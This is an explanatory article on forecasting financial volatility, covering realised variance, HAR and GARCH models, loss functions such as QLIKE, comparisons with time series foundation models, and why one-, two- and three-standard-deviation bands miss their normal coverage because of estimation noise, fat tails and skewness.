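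Shorter intervals give still better estimates in theory, but trades alternate between dealers' buying and selling prices. Over a few seconds, this bouncing can be much larger than the real price movement and inflate the sum. Five minutes is the usual compromise. Thinly traded shares may need longer intervals, which increase sampling error.

Pollok (2022), in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, points out that realised variance for shares leaves out the price change from one day's close to the next day's opening, which is often substantial. A band for the close-to-close return will therefore be too narrow if its width comes from intraday returns alone.

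Realised versions of GARCH correct for this with a second equation, estimated from the data, that relates realised variance to the variance of the full daily return. Chang applied a realised EGARCH model to Japan's Nikkei 225 index from 2010 to 2017, and it forecast better than GARCH models that used only daily returns. Using the range between the highest and lowest prices within each interval improved the forecasts further. In theory, a measure based on these ranges has about a fifth of the sampling variance of one based on the same number of returns.

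The most popular forecasting model built on realised variance is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009. It is an ordinary regression on the latest day's realised variance and its averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days:

$$\widehat{RV}_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 RV_t + \beta_2 RV_t^{(5)} + \beta_3 RV_t^{(22)}$$

Corsi's idea was that traders with daily, weekly and monthly horizons each contribute to volatility. The three averages also imitate the slow fading that GARCH misses. HAR is another moving average, with weights that fall in steps. If the three slopes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the latest day has a weight of 0.4 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/22, or 47 percent. The four days before it have about 7 percent each, and the remaining seventeen have 0.9 percent each. EWMA with λ at 0.94 gives the latest day only 6 percent. HAR can rely so heavily on one day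 because realised variance measures that day's variance far better than a single squared return does.

Many forecasters fit HAR to the logarithm of realised variance instead, which keeps forecasts positive and reduces the influence of extreme days. Another variant, HARQ, gives the latest day less weight when its realised variance is likely to contain a large measurement error.

### What option prices imply

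The price of an option depends on how much the underlying share may move before the option expires. In the standard formula of Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, volatility is the one input that nobody can look up. Traders solve for the implied volatility, which is the volatility at which the formula gives the option's market price.

Ignoring interest and dividends, the formula gives a price of about 0.4 × share price × annual volatility × √(years to expiry) for an option to buy a share at about its current price. A one-month option that costs 2.30 on a share trading at 100 thus implies a volatility of about 20 percent a year, or 1.26 percent a day.

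Option prices can reflect upcoming events, such as an election next week, that don't show up in past returns. But the implied volatility calculated from an option's price covers the whole period until expiry, so a trader who wants a forecast for tomorrow has to separate tomorrow's volatility from the rest. Implied volatility also includes a risk premium. Many investors dislike sudden increases in volatility and pay extra for options that protect against them, so the implied volatility of a share index has usually been higher than the volatility that followed. Forecast bands based on implied volatility tend to be too wide unless this premium is corrected for.

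### A target that nobody sees

The obvious way to compare these forecasts is to check each one against the squared return on the day it forecasts. If the mean is zero and the forecast is right, the squared return equals the forecast variance on average, but on any single day it may be far from it. With normal returns, the squared return is less than a quarter of the true variance on 38 percent of days and more than four times as large on 5 percent.

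In the 1990s, regressions of squared returns on GARCH forecasts typically explained only a few percent of the variation, and some economists concluded that the forecasts were of little use. Torben Andersen and Bollerslev showed in 1998 that even a perfect forecast would score badly on this test. If returns follow a GARCH(1,1) model with normal shocks and the forecaster knows the parameters exactly, the share of the variation explained is

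$$R^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{1-\beta^2-2\alpha\beta}$$

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, changes in variance account for 14 percent of the variation in squared returns, and the random shock accounts for the rest. The share from changes in variance can't exceed one third as long as the kurtosis of returns is finite.

Andersen and colleagues illustrate the point with 2,500 simulated days in which the true volatility is known. The GARCH forecasts were by construction the best possible from daily returns, and they followed the true volatility fairly well, though they misjudged some of its peaks. The same forecasts would have looked very poor if they had been compared with squared returns.

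Realised variance is a much better stand-in. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, ran similar regressions for 50 assets using realised volatility, the square root of realised variance. One-day forecasts from the logarithmic HAR explained 52 percent of the variation on average, but forecasts for a single day 22 trading days ahead explained only 6 percent. Better measurement can do little to raise that second figure, because most of what will move prices a month from now has not happened yet.

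### Losses that survive a noisy stand-in

A loss function assigns a penalty based on the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the forecasting method with the lowest average penalty is ranked best. When the outcome is a noisy stand-in for the true variance, some loss functions rank the wrong method best, no matter how much data there is.

Some error measures favour variance forecasts that are too low. One is the average absolute difference between the squared return and the forecast variance. The forecast that minimises it is the median squared return, which for normal returns is only 0.455 times the variance. The corresponding forecast standard deviation is about a third too low, and its two-standard-deviation bands contain 82 percent of returns. Another such measure is the average squared difference between the absolute return and the forecast standard deviation. It favours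 a forecast that is 20 percent too low, because the average absolute normal return is 0.8 standard deviations.

The squared error between the squared return and the forecast variance *h* does not have this defect. If the true variance is σ², the expected loss is

$$E\left[(r^2-h)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(r^2) + (\sigma^2-h)^2$$

The noise contributes the first term, which is the same for every forecast and so cannot change their order. In 2011 Andrew Patton worked out which loss functions have this property. They rank forecasts by expected loss in the same order as the true variance would, provided that the stand-in is right on average given what was known beforehand. Squared error on variances is one of them. Another is QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood:

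$$L = \frac{RV}{h} - \ln\frac{RV}{h} - 1$$

Fitting a GARCH model by maximum likelihood minimises QLIKE, apart from terms that do not involve the forecast, with the squared return in place of realised variance. The loss is zero when the forecast equals the outcome. If the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.07. QLIKE therefore penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, which suits a risk manager.

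It also depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a forecast of half the true variance gets the same penalty on a calm day as in a crisis. With squared errors, a day with three times the usual standard deviation has nine times the variance, so the same percentage error counts 81 times as much. A few weeks of turmoil can therefore determine which forecast ranks best.

Patton's proviso about the stand-in matters when realised variance leaves out the overnight move. This measure is then lower on average than the full day's variance, so it can favour models whose forecasts are too low.

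### Does anything beat GARCH(1,1)?

Lunde and Hansen (2005), in *A forecast comparison of volatility models*, compared 330 ARCH-type models on the German mark–dollar exchange rate and IBM shares. Among so many models, a few will beat any benchmark by luck, so they tested whether the best results were better than luck alone would produce across that many models. They found no evidence that any model outperformed GARCH(1,1) for the exchange rate, but models with a leverage effect clearly outperformed it for IBM shares.

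Each test period was only about 250 days long, so small advantages could have gone undetected. The R-bloggers post *Does anything NOT beat the GARCH(1,1)?* repeated the exercise for the S&P 500 over 1,500 days and found that most models beat GARCH(1,1) with normal shocks. However, it scored the models on their VaR forecasts, which depend on the assumed shape of the return distribution as well as on the variance.

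Few of these comparisons include a plain moving average. *The Forecasting Ability of GARCH Models for the 2003–07 Crisis* describes an early exception in its literature review. In a 1989 study, Akgiray forecast the monthly variances of a broad American share index for 1983 to 1986, and GARCH(1,1) did better than ARCH, historical volatility and EWMA. The test covered only 48 months, and a monthly horizon favours GARCH because its forecasts return to a long-run level.

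In *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, Brownlees, Engle and Kelly (2011) compared models on share indices and exchange rates from 1990 to 2008. They also separately examined the last months of 2008, when volatility came close to record levels during the financial crisis. Even then, one-day forecasts were close to actual volatility. Volatility also did not exceed what risk managers should have allowed for in their 1 percent intervals up to a month earlier. The ranking of the models hardly depended on the forecast horizon.

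Volatility in late 2008 stayed extreme for weeks, so a model that updates daily had time to adjust. This makes the one-day result less surprising. We can learn little from it about whether anyone could have foreseen the rise in volatility months in advance.

### Machine learning and pretrained models

HAR has since replaced GARCH(1,1) as the usual benchmark. Pollok forecast the daily realised variance of all S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2019, using regressions with many predictors, models based on a few common factors, and combinations of models. It was hard to clearly beat the benchmarks on the usual measures of error, but small improvements in accuracy produced economically significant gains in option portfolios chosen with the forecasts. An option trader profits from differences between a forecast and the variance implied by option prices, which average forecast error does not measure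 directly.

Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, had more success with the shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Some of their methods used regression trees, which sort days into groups and predict the average outcome for each group. In their illustration for Apple, if volatility was below 18 percent a year the day before, the forecast is about 18 percent. At the other end, if volatility was above 26 percent the day before and above 28 percent over the past week, the forecast is 46 percent. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data.

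Machine learning beat HAR and its extensions even when its only inputs were HAR's daily, weekly and monthly averages. The advantage grew with the horizon, which Christensen and colleagues attribute to forecasts that fade more slowly after a shock. Adding predictors improved machine learning substantially but did little for HAR, or made it worse, unless a penalty on large coefficients kept the regression from fitting noise. The differences between methods were smaller and less often significant for VaR computed from the forecasts.

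The newest methods are time series foundation models. These are neural networks trained on huge collections of series about weather, energy, retail sales and other subjects, and they can forecast a new series without any training on it. Brini compared nine of them with eight econometric models on 40 American shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, using data that ended in January 2026. Brini re-estimated the econometric models every day on the latest 1,000 days and gave most of the foundation models the same 1,000 days as input.

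The table gives each model's QLIKE divided by the logarithmic HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets, so a figure below 1 is better than the logarithmic HAR. The last column comes from a procedure that eliminates models for each asset until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable from the best.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days | 22 days | Assets on which it survives, 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
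| Logarithmic HAR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 94% |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 | 92% |
| HARQ | 1.264 | 1.194 | 1.078 | 78% |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 100% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 | 98% |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 | 94% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 | 18% |
| Chronos-Bolt, larger version | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 | 6% |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 | 74% |
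| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 | 50% |

Of the nine foundation models, only Tiny Time Mixers beats the logarithmic HAR at all three horizons, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent. It is also the smallest, with fewer than a million parameters. Which foundation model is used matters far more than whether the best of them replaces the logarithmic HAR, a regression with four coefficients.

The survival rates in the last column depend on how consistent the differences in loss are, as well as how large. A model with erratic errors is harder to eliminate than one that is slightly worse nearly every day. Lag-Llama survives on half the assets with losses 54 percent above the benchmark, while Moirai 2.0 survives on only 18 percent with losses 4 percent above it.

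Much of the small advantage of Tiny Time Mixers comes from the level of its forecasts. All the models' variance forecasts were too low, partly because Brini squared their volatility forecasts, and the square of an average is less than the average of the squares. Across models and horizons, realised variance exceeded the squared forecasts by 3 to 72 percent on average. After Brini adjusted the level of every model's forecasts, Tiny Time Mixers no longer beat the logarithmic HAR at one and five days, though it was still the most accurate at 22 days.

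Brini also calculated what the forecasts would be worth to an investor who adjusts a holding every day to keep its volatility at 20 percent a year. A perfect forecast would be worth 4 percent of wealth a year. The logarithmic HAR's forecasts were worth 3.54 percent, and those from Tiny Time Mixers about 0.02 percentage points more. With trading costs, the gap widened to 0.21 points, mainly because the Tiny Time Mixers forecasts changed less from day to day and so required less trading. The elimination procedure kept a simple average of the two models' forecasts on 98 to 100 percent of assets, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them.

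Some foundation models may have been trained on market data from the test period. Brini thinks this is unlikely to explain the results, since most of the models lost and the winner has the least capacity to memorise.

### Judging a forecast after one period

All of these comparisons need hundreds of days of data. A newly listed share doesn't have that much history, and a newly merged company effectively doesn't either. In *Online Forecast Evaluation with High-Frequency Proxies*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way to judge a volatility forecast after a single period.

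Li and colleagues judge forecasts using the known distribution of the error in the stand-in for true volatility, whereas most comparisons treat that error as a nuisance that averages out. Over a short enough interval, returns behave almost as if they were normal with constant volatility, so the distribution of the ratio of estimated to true volatility can be calculated in advance. They use this distribution and the estimate to construct a 95 percent confidence interval for the true volatility, and accept a forecast only if it falls inside the interval.

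A single daily return is far too noisy to judge a volatility forecast by. With equal tails, a return of 1 percent is compatible with any standard deviation between about 0.45 and 32 percent. Li and colleagues instead use the high, low, opening and closing prices of each five-minute interval. They multiply the high-low range by 0.811, subtract 0.369 times the absolute return, and scale the result to the length of the interval. With QLIKE as the loss, a forecast is acceptable if it lies between 0.64 and 1.69 times the estimate. Combining five one-minute intervals narrows these limits to 0.81 and 1.26 times.

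The first test used simulated prices, for which the true volatility is known. With one-minute data, the true volatility passed 95 percent of the time, as it should, while a constant forecast passed only 47 percent of the time. HAR passed 82 percent of the time at a horizon of five minutes but only 46 percent at four hours, because it does not account for the daily pattern of busier trading near the open and the close. A new version of HAR that includes this pattern passed 87 percent of the time at five minutes and 66 percent at four hours. The test was much weaker with a single five-minute interval, and even the constant forecast passed 77 percent of the time.

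The main application was to Arm Holdings, a chip designer whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq at noon on 14 September 2023. Arm had no past returns to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained three models on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, rescaled its volatility to match Arm's, and gradually replaced the fund's data with Arm's. The first forecasts failed. For roughly the next 45 minutes all three models passed, perhaps mostly because the intervals were so wide. As volatility fell from about 20 percent per day at the start to around 5 percent per day one hour before the close, the intervals narrowed and some forecasts fell outside them.

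The table shows how often forecasts were acceptable over Arm's first 100 trading days, with QLIKE as the loss. The GARCH model in the first row also accounts for the daily pattern.

| Model | 5 minutes ahead | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with daily rhythm | 69% | 64% | 62% | 61% |
| HAR | 75% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| HAR with daily rhythm | 78% | 73% | 71% | 69% |

At each horizon, every difference between two models was statistically significant, and the results were similar for five other newly listed shares. No model came close to the 95 percent that a perfect forecast would reach.

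A single test result is weak evidence, whether the forecast passes or fails. When the interval is wide, poor forecasts pass easily. Even a perfect forecast fails 5 percent of the time, or about four times in a trading day of 78 five-minute intervals. Li and colleagues offer a version of the test that evaluates a whole sequence of forecasts jointly and accounts for these false alarms.

### When a moving standard deviation is good enough

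A moving standard deviation has two faults, noise and delay, and QLIKE gives a rough measure of each. If volatility is constant and returns are normal, the noise in an *n*-day window adds roughly 1/*n* to the average loss, or about 0.05 for 20 days and 0.004 for 250 days. For EWMA with λ at 0.94, noise adds about 0.03. Delay can add far more. On the twentieth day after the true standard deviation has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, a 250-day window still forecasts about 1.11 percent, and the loss for that day is 1.05. A few weeks of such errors add more loss than the window's lower noise avoids in a calm year, so a long window is a poor choice for any market in which volatility can jump.

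With a short window or exponential weights, the method is good enough for one-day bands on many assets, particularly exchange rates. EWMA has nearly the same form as GARCH(1,1) when persistence is high, and Lunde and Hansen found nothing better than GARCH(1,1) for the mark-dollar exchange rate. The method also needs no estimation, so there is no risk of an optimiser settling on strange parameters, and it works for an asset with only a few months of history.

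For shares and share indices, an asymmetric GARCH model is the better choice even one day ahead, because the sign of today's return helps forecast volatility and a moving standard deviation ignores it. Where reliable intraday prices exist, HAR has an even larger advantage in its input data, but its forecasts must be adjusted for the overnight move before they can be used for daily bands. Brini's comparison includes neither GARCH nor a moving standard deviation, so it does not measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using only daily returns.

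GARCH's advantage also grows with the horizon. Its ten-day forecasts differ little from scaled EWMA forecasts, but over several months EWMA bands are much too wide after turbulence and too narrow after a calm spell, because EWMA has no long-run level for variance to return to.

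## Why one, two and three standard deviations need not cover 68, 95 and 99.7 percent

The 68, 95 and 99.7 percent figures apply when returns are normal and the forecaster knows their standard deviation exactly. Neither is true in practice. Noise in the estimated standard deviation, fat tails and skewness each change the share of returns inside the bands in a different way.

### Dividing by an estimate

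Suppose returns really are normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ that never changes. The forecaster doesn't know σ and uses a 20-day moving standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. The standardised return is then

$$\frac{r}{\hat\sigma} = \frac{r/\sigma}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/\sigma^2}}$$

The numerator is a standard normal variable. Twenty times the ratio under the square root is the sum of 20 squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. The new return is not in the window, so the numerator and denominator are independent. The whole fraction therefore follows Student's t-distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. William Gosset, writing as "Student", introduced the distribution in 1908 to deal with small samples. It is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and it approaches the normal as the degrees of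 freedom increase.

In general, an *n*-day window gives *n* degrees of freedom. The last column below shows how many forecast standard deviations a band needs on each side to reach the normal coverage of 68.27, 95.45 and 99.73 percent.

| Window | Inside 1 | Inside 2 | Inside 3 | Misses beyond 3, relative to normal | Standard deviations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 63.7% | 89.8% | 97.0% | 11 times | 1.11, 2.65, 5.51 |
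| 20 days | 67.1% | 94.1% | 99.3% | 2.6 times | 1.03, 2.13, 3.42 |
| 60 days | 67.9% | 95.0% | 99.6% | 1.5 times | 1.01, 2.04, 3.13 |
| 250 days | 68.2% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 1.1 times | 1.00, 2.01, 3.03 |

The 20-day forecast's three-standard-deviation band misses on about 0.7 percent of days instead of the normal 0.27 percent, although the forecast variance is right on average. This happens because forecasts that are too low add more misses than forecasts that are too high remove. A typical error for a 20-day window is 16 percent. If the forecast is 16 percent too low, the band reaches only 2.52 true standard deviations and misses 1.17 percent of the time. If it is 16 percent too high, the band misses 0.05 percent of the time. These rates average 0.61 percent, more than double the normal rate. At one standard deviation, the added and removed misses nearly cancel, so the number of days inside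 the band hardly changes.

Each band needs its own correction factor. With a 20-day window, the forecaster has to multiply the width by 1.03 at one standard deviation, 1.07 at two and 1.14 at three to cover 68, 95 and 99.7 percent. A risk manager who needs 99.73 percent coverage should therefore widen the band to 3.42 forecast standard deviations. An analyst who only wants to check whether the method works as it should can leave the bands unchanged and compare their observed coverage with 67.1, 94.1 and 99.3 percent.

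Subtracting the sample mean lowers coverage slightly further, because the centre of the band is then also estimated. For a 20-day window, coverage falls to 93.4 percent at two standard deviations and 99.1 percent at three. EWMA with λ at 0.94 is about as noisy as a 32-day window, so under the same assumptions its bands cover roughly 67.5, 94.6 and 99.5 percent at one, two and three standard deviations.

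The t-distribution gives an exact answer only in this simple case. A GARCH forecast depends on several estimated parameters, and their errors affect the band in more complicated ways. In *Empirical Issues in Value-at-Risk*, Bams and Wielhouwer (2001) simulate the effect by drawing many sets of parameters from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with a spread that reflects how uncertain the estimates are. They calculate VaR for each set and use the standard deviation of the results to measure the uncertainty in VaR. They argue that a bank should adjust its best estimate of VaR to allow for this uncertainty. They also see a trade-off in choosing a model, because one with a flexible tail can fit extreme returns better, but the shape of that tail has to be estimated from a handful of observations.

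*Risk Models–at–Risk* (Boucher, Daníelsson and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations in which the relative error in VaR was between 5 and 15 percent in the simplest case, with normal returns and 250 observations. It could reach 200 percent for a complicated process and a small sample. If returns are normal and a 99 percent VaR is 15 percent too low, losses exceed it 2.4 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. An error that large is uncommon with 250 observations, since the standard error of the volatility estimate is only 4.5 percent, but it may last for months at a bank because the estimation window changes slowly.

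### What fat tails do to each band

Fat tails would change the number of returns inside each band even if the forecaster knew the standard deviation exactly. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised return, is the usual measure of fat tails. A return five standard deviations from the mean adds 625 times as much to this average as a return one standard deviation away, so kurtosis depends mostly on extreme returns. Many authors subtract 3, the kurtosis of the normal distribution, and report the result as excess kurtosis.

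Student's t-distribution is also a convenient model for fat-tailed returns. Its degrees of freedom then describe the returns and don't depend on the window length. With ν degrees of freedom the variance is ν/(ν − 2), so the distribution must be rescaled before it is compared with the normal. With 4 degrees of freedom, the variance is 2. Dividing the t variable by √2 gives it a standard deviation of 1, so a band of two standard deviations extends to 2√2, or about 2.83, on the original scale.

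| Distribution, standard deviation 1 | Kurtosis | Inside 1 | Inside 2 | Inside 3 | Misses beyond 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 68.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% | 2.7 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 4 | 71.0% | 95.1% | 99.3% | 7.3 |
| Student-t, 6 degrees | 6 | 73.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 10.4 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees | infinite | 77.0% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 13.2 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees | infinite | 81.8% | 95.9% | 98.6% | 13.8 |

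Under a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, returns beyond three standard deviations are about five times as common as under the normal distribution, but coverage at two standard deviations is almost the same. A few very large returns add a lot to the variance, so more of the other returns must be small to keep the standard deviation at 1. The t distribution has more returns than the normal near the centre and in the far tails, and fewer in between. These differences nearly cancel at two standard deviations, so an analyst who checks only the 95 percent band would learn almost nothing about the tails. This fits Hendricks's finding that almost every method did well at 95 percent and fell short at 99.

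Fat tails, estimation noise and forecasts that are too low all increase the misses beyond three standard deviations. The share of outcomes within one standard deviation helps to distinguish fat tails from the other two. Fat tails raise that share well above 68 percent, while estimation noise lowers it by about one percentage point and forecasts that are 20 percent too low reduce it to 58 percent.

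In real tests these effects combine. Suppose returns follow the t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, and the forecast is 25 percent too low on half of all days and 25 percent too high on the other half. An error of 25 percent is typical for a 20-day window when the kurtosis is 6. The one, two and three standard deviation bands then cover 71, 93 and 98.2 percent of returns. Coverage within one standard deviation is close to the normal 68 percent, but misses beyond three standard deviations are almost seven times as common as under a normal distribution.

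By Chebyshev's inequality, a distribution with a finite variance, whatever its shape, has at most 1/*k*² of its values *k* or more standard deviations from the mean. At most 25 percent of returns can therefore be two or more standard deviations away, and at most 11.1 percent can be three or more away. Realistic distributions stay far below these limits.

Greg Morris (2022), writing for the website StockCharts, gives an example that comes close to the limit. Over 1,260 days, or about five years, the Dow Jones Industrial Average had a mean daily return of 0.07 percent and a standard deviation of 0.71 percent. Morris used these figures to set a band of three standard deviations around the mean, and 118 of the next 1,260 daily returns fell outside it. The normal distribution implies 3.4. Morris gives 1.7, which counts only one side of the band. He concludes that "Gaussian (bell-curve) statistics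 are not appropriate for market analysis".

However, fat tails can explain only a small part of this. A t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation would give 17 misses, whereas normal returns would have produced all 118 if volatility had risen to 1.27 percent a day. The example is therefore much better evidence for Morris's other complaint, that a past standard deviation may be a poor guide to the future.

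### Tails before and after allowing for volatility

Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, listed statistical regularities shared by many markets and instruments. One is heavy tails. Another is conditional heavy tails, which means that returns still have heavy tails after a correction for volatility clustering. If volatility changes, daily returns over a long period have heavy tails even when each day's return is normally distributed, because the period mixes calm days with volatile ones. Dividing returns by a good volatility forecast removes this part of the heavy tails, so only the remaining part should affect the coverage of a band that adapts to volatility.

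Drissi (2026), in *Lévy-Flow Models*, reports figures for the S&P 500 before any such correction. From 2000 to 2025 the index had 6,514 daily returns with a standard deviation of 1.22 percent and an excess kurtosis of 10.59, so its kurtosis was 13.6. Drissi also estimated a tail exponent, which describes how quickly extreme returns become rarer. If the tail follows a power law with exponent α, the probability of a return larger than *x* is roughly

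$$P(|r|>x) \approx Cx^{-\alpha}$$

for large *x*, where *C* is a constant. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Drissi's estimate was 2.52, in line with earlier findings for shares. At that exponent, a return twice as large is 5.7 times as rare. Under a normal distribution, a return beyond six standard deviations is more than a million times as rare as one beyond three.

The estimate comes from Hill's method, which divides each of the largest absolute returns by a threshold just below them, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal of that average. If the logarithms average 0.4, the estimated exponent is 2.5. The result depends on how far out the threshold lies. For a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whose true exponent is 4, the method gives only about 3.2 if it uses the largest 5 percent of returns. An estimate of 2.52 may therefore overstate how fat the tails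 are, though it would still suggest something like a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

Correcting for volatility makes the tails thinner but does not make them normal. Boucher and colleagues modelled daily returns on the Dow from 1990 to 2011 with two GARCH equations for volatility, switching between them according to the state of the market. They still needed a t-distribution with 5.56 degrees of freedom to describe the standardised returns. That distribution has a kurtosis of 6.8 and puts about 74, 95.0 and 98.9 percent of returns within one, two and three standard deviations, with four times as many misses beyond three as under the normal distribution. Palomar, in the textbook chapter *Stylized facts*, also warns against ignoring the heavy tails of daily returns, even after correcting for volatility clustering.

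Engle's bands for the S&P 500 suggest somewhat thinner tails. Returns fell outside them on 75 of 10,667 days, or 0.70 percent, which is close to the rate for a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. However, the periods and models differ, and a count of misses beyond one threshold cannot determine a whole distribution. It seems reasonable to expect coverage between 98.5 and 99.3 percent at three standard deviations from a good daily model of a share index. An analyst who requires 99.7 percent will reject nearly every model, including ones that forecast volatility well.

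### If the variance is infinite

Mandelbrot raised a more basic objection, that the variance of returns can be infinite. If returns follow a power law, the average of their *p*-th power is finite only if *p* is smaller than the exponent. The variance is an average of squares, so it is finite only if the exponent is above 2. Mandelbrot put the exponent for cotton prices at about 1.7, which makes their variance infinite.

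The trader and essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb has extended the objection to distributions with a finite variance. When tails are very fat, a few rare events account for much of the spread that a standard deviation is supposed to measure, and the data may not include them. Taleb also argues that when someone reports a ten-standard-deviation event, the model behind the standard deviations is probably wrong.

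A calculation supports Taleb's last point. An analyst might be 99.9 percent sure that standardised returns are normal and assign the remaining 0.1 percent to a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. A return beyond five standard deviations has a probability of 0.0000006 under the normal distribution and 0.0021 under the t. If the first return the analyst sees is that large, the probability of the t-distribution rises from 0.1 to 79 percent.

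The claim that the variance is infinite has less support. Drissi's estimate of the tail exponent is 2.52, above the 2 needed for a finite variance, and the method tends to underestimate the exponent for distributions like the t. If the estimate used the largest 5 percent of returns, its standard error would be about 0.14 for independent data. Volatility clustering makes the true error larger, so the exponent is less clearly above 2 than that figure suggests. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (Chaouch and Bouchentouf, 2026) models standardised returns with power-law tails and requires an exponent above 2, because returns with infinite variance cannot be scaled to a variance of 1.

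Returns over longer periods are also evidence against infinite variance. In Mandelbrot's 1963 model, sums of independent daily changes keep the same fat-tailed shape however many days are added. If the variance is finite, the sums should gradually look more normal as more days are added. Cont's list includes this tendency, under the name aggregational Gaussianity.

Part of the objection still holds, because kurtosis is finite only if the tail exponent is above 4. If the exponent for raw returns is around 3, their true kurtosis is infinite, and the 13.6 for the S&P 500 only describes those 6,514 days. With an exponent of 3, eight times as much data would typically double the sample kurtosis.

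In the crash of 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20.5 percent, almost 22 times the standard deviation of 0.94 percent in Engle's sample. That day supplies about 4.5 percent of the sum of squares for all 10,667 days, so leaving it out lowers the standard deviation only from 0.94 to 0.92 percent. But it adds about 21 to the kurtosis, seven times the kurtosis of a normal distribution. The standard deviation of a long sample is therefore fairly robust to one crash, but its kurtosis may depend mostly on whether the sample includes one.

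Infinite kurtosis also makes the variance slower to estimate. The formula for the standard error of a moving standard deviation contains κ, so it no longer works. When κ is finite, halving the error takes four times as much data. With a tail exponent of 3 it takes eight times as much, and with an exponent of 2.5 it takes 32 times as much. These figures assume constant volatility, which no market maintains long enough to collect that much data.

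A more immediate problem with fat tails is that the standard deviation estimated from a short window can be too low on most days. Suppose a price moves by 1 percent on 99 percent of days and by 10 percent on the rest, with rises and falls equally likely. The true standard deviation is 1.41 percent. A 20-day window contains no large move 82 percent of the time, and the estimate is then 1 percent, which is 29 percent too low. If the window contains one large move, the estimate is 2.44 percent. The variance estimate is still right on average.

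An analyst can still count misses when the variance is infinite, because each return is either inside or outside its band and the long-run share inside can still be well defined. The moving standard deviation then only measures how much prices moved recently. The analyst can no longer convert a number of standard deviations into a percentage using a theoretical distribution whose variance matches the forecast. The problem is probably less severe for daily share returns. Boucher and colleagues found 5.56 degrees of freedom after correcting for volatility, which implies that standardised returns have a finite kurtosis, even if raw returns do not.

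### Too many misses below, too few above

A distribution can also be lopsided, which skewness measures as the average cube of the standardised return. Cubing keeps the sign, so large falls make skewness negative and large rises make it positive. Any symmetric distribution with a finite third moment has a skewness of zero. Drissi found a skewness of −0.35 for the S&P 500, and Cont lists an asymmetry between gains and losses among his regularities.

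Even mild skewness can make outcomes fall beyond one side of a band more often than the other, without much change in the total share outside the band. The table compares the normal distribution with a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve, flipped so that its long tail is on the side of losses. The flipped distribution has a skewness of −0.35, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

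| Returns | Below −2 | Above +2 | Total beyond 2 | Below −3 | Above +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Skewed, −0.35 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 0.41% | 0.01% |

Over 1,000 days, an analyst would expect about 44 of the skewed returns to fall outside the two-standard-deviation band, compared with 45 or 46 if returns were normal. The totals are almost the same, but 31 of the 44 misses are losses, compared with 23 under the normal distribution. An investor who holds the shares therefore faces about a third more bad surprises than if returns were normal, while one who has bet on a fall faces only slightly more than half as many. At three standard deviations, nearly all the misses are losses.

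The analyst should count misses below and above the band separately and compare each number with its own target. The total is enough only when errors on both sides matter equally. A bank testing its VaR has to count misses on the loss side, because VaR concerns only losses and can fail even when the two-sided coverage is exactly right.

Unequal numbers of misses above and below the band do not always mean skewness. Of Morris's 118 misses, 69 were below the band and 49 above it, even though the index usually rises over time. A fair coin tossed 118 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time, and the misses probably came in clusters, which makes uneven splits more likely. In a second five-year test of the Dow, 62 misses were below and 54 above. Together, the two results are only weak evidence of asymmetry.

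A wrong mean can also produce unequal counts, because it puts the whole band too high or too low. For daily returns the effect is small. If the true mean of the S&P 500 is 0.03 percent and the forecaster sets it to zero, normally distributed returns fall above a band of two standard deviations 2.5 percent of the time and below it 2.1 percent of the time. Share indices show the opposite asymmetry, so leaving out a small positive mean cannot explain an excess of losses.

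Counting misses on each side separately is also safer than relying on skewness. Skewness is finite only if the tail exponent is above 3, and extreme days distort it nearly as badly as they distort kurtosis. The 1987 crash alone lowers the skewness of Engle's sample by almost 1, nearly three times Drissi's figure for 2000 to 2025, but it adds only one miss to the count on the lower side.

### The Nasdaq on 5 November 2026

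The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology shares, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) linked the fall to the Democrats' election gains, which raised fears of tougher scrutiny of AI and data centres. The fall was at most about 5.5 times the standard deviation of daily returns over the previous 20 trading days, calculated with the mean set to zero.

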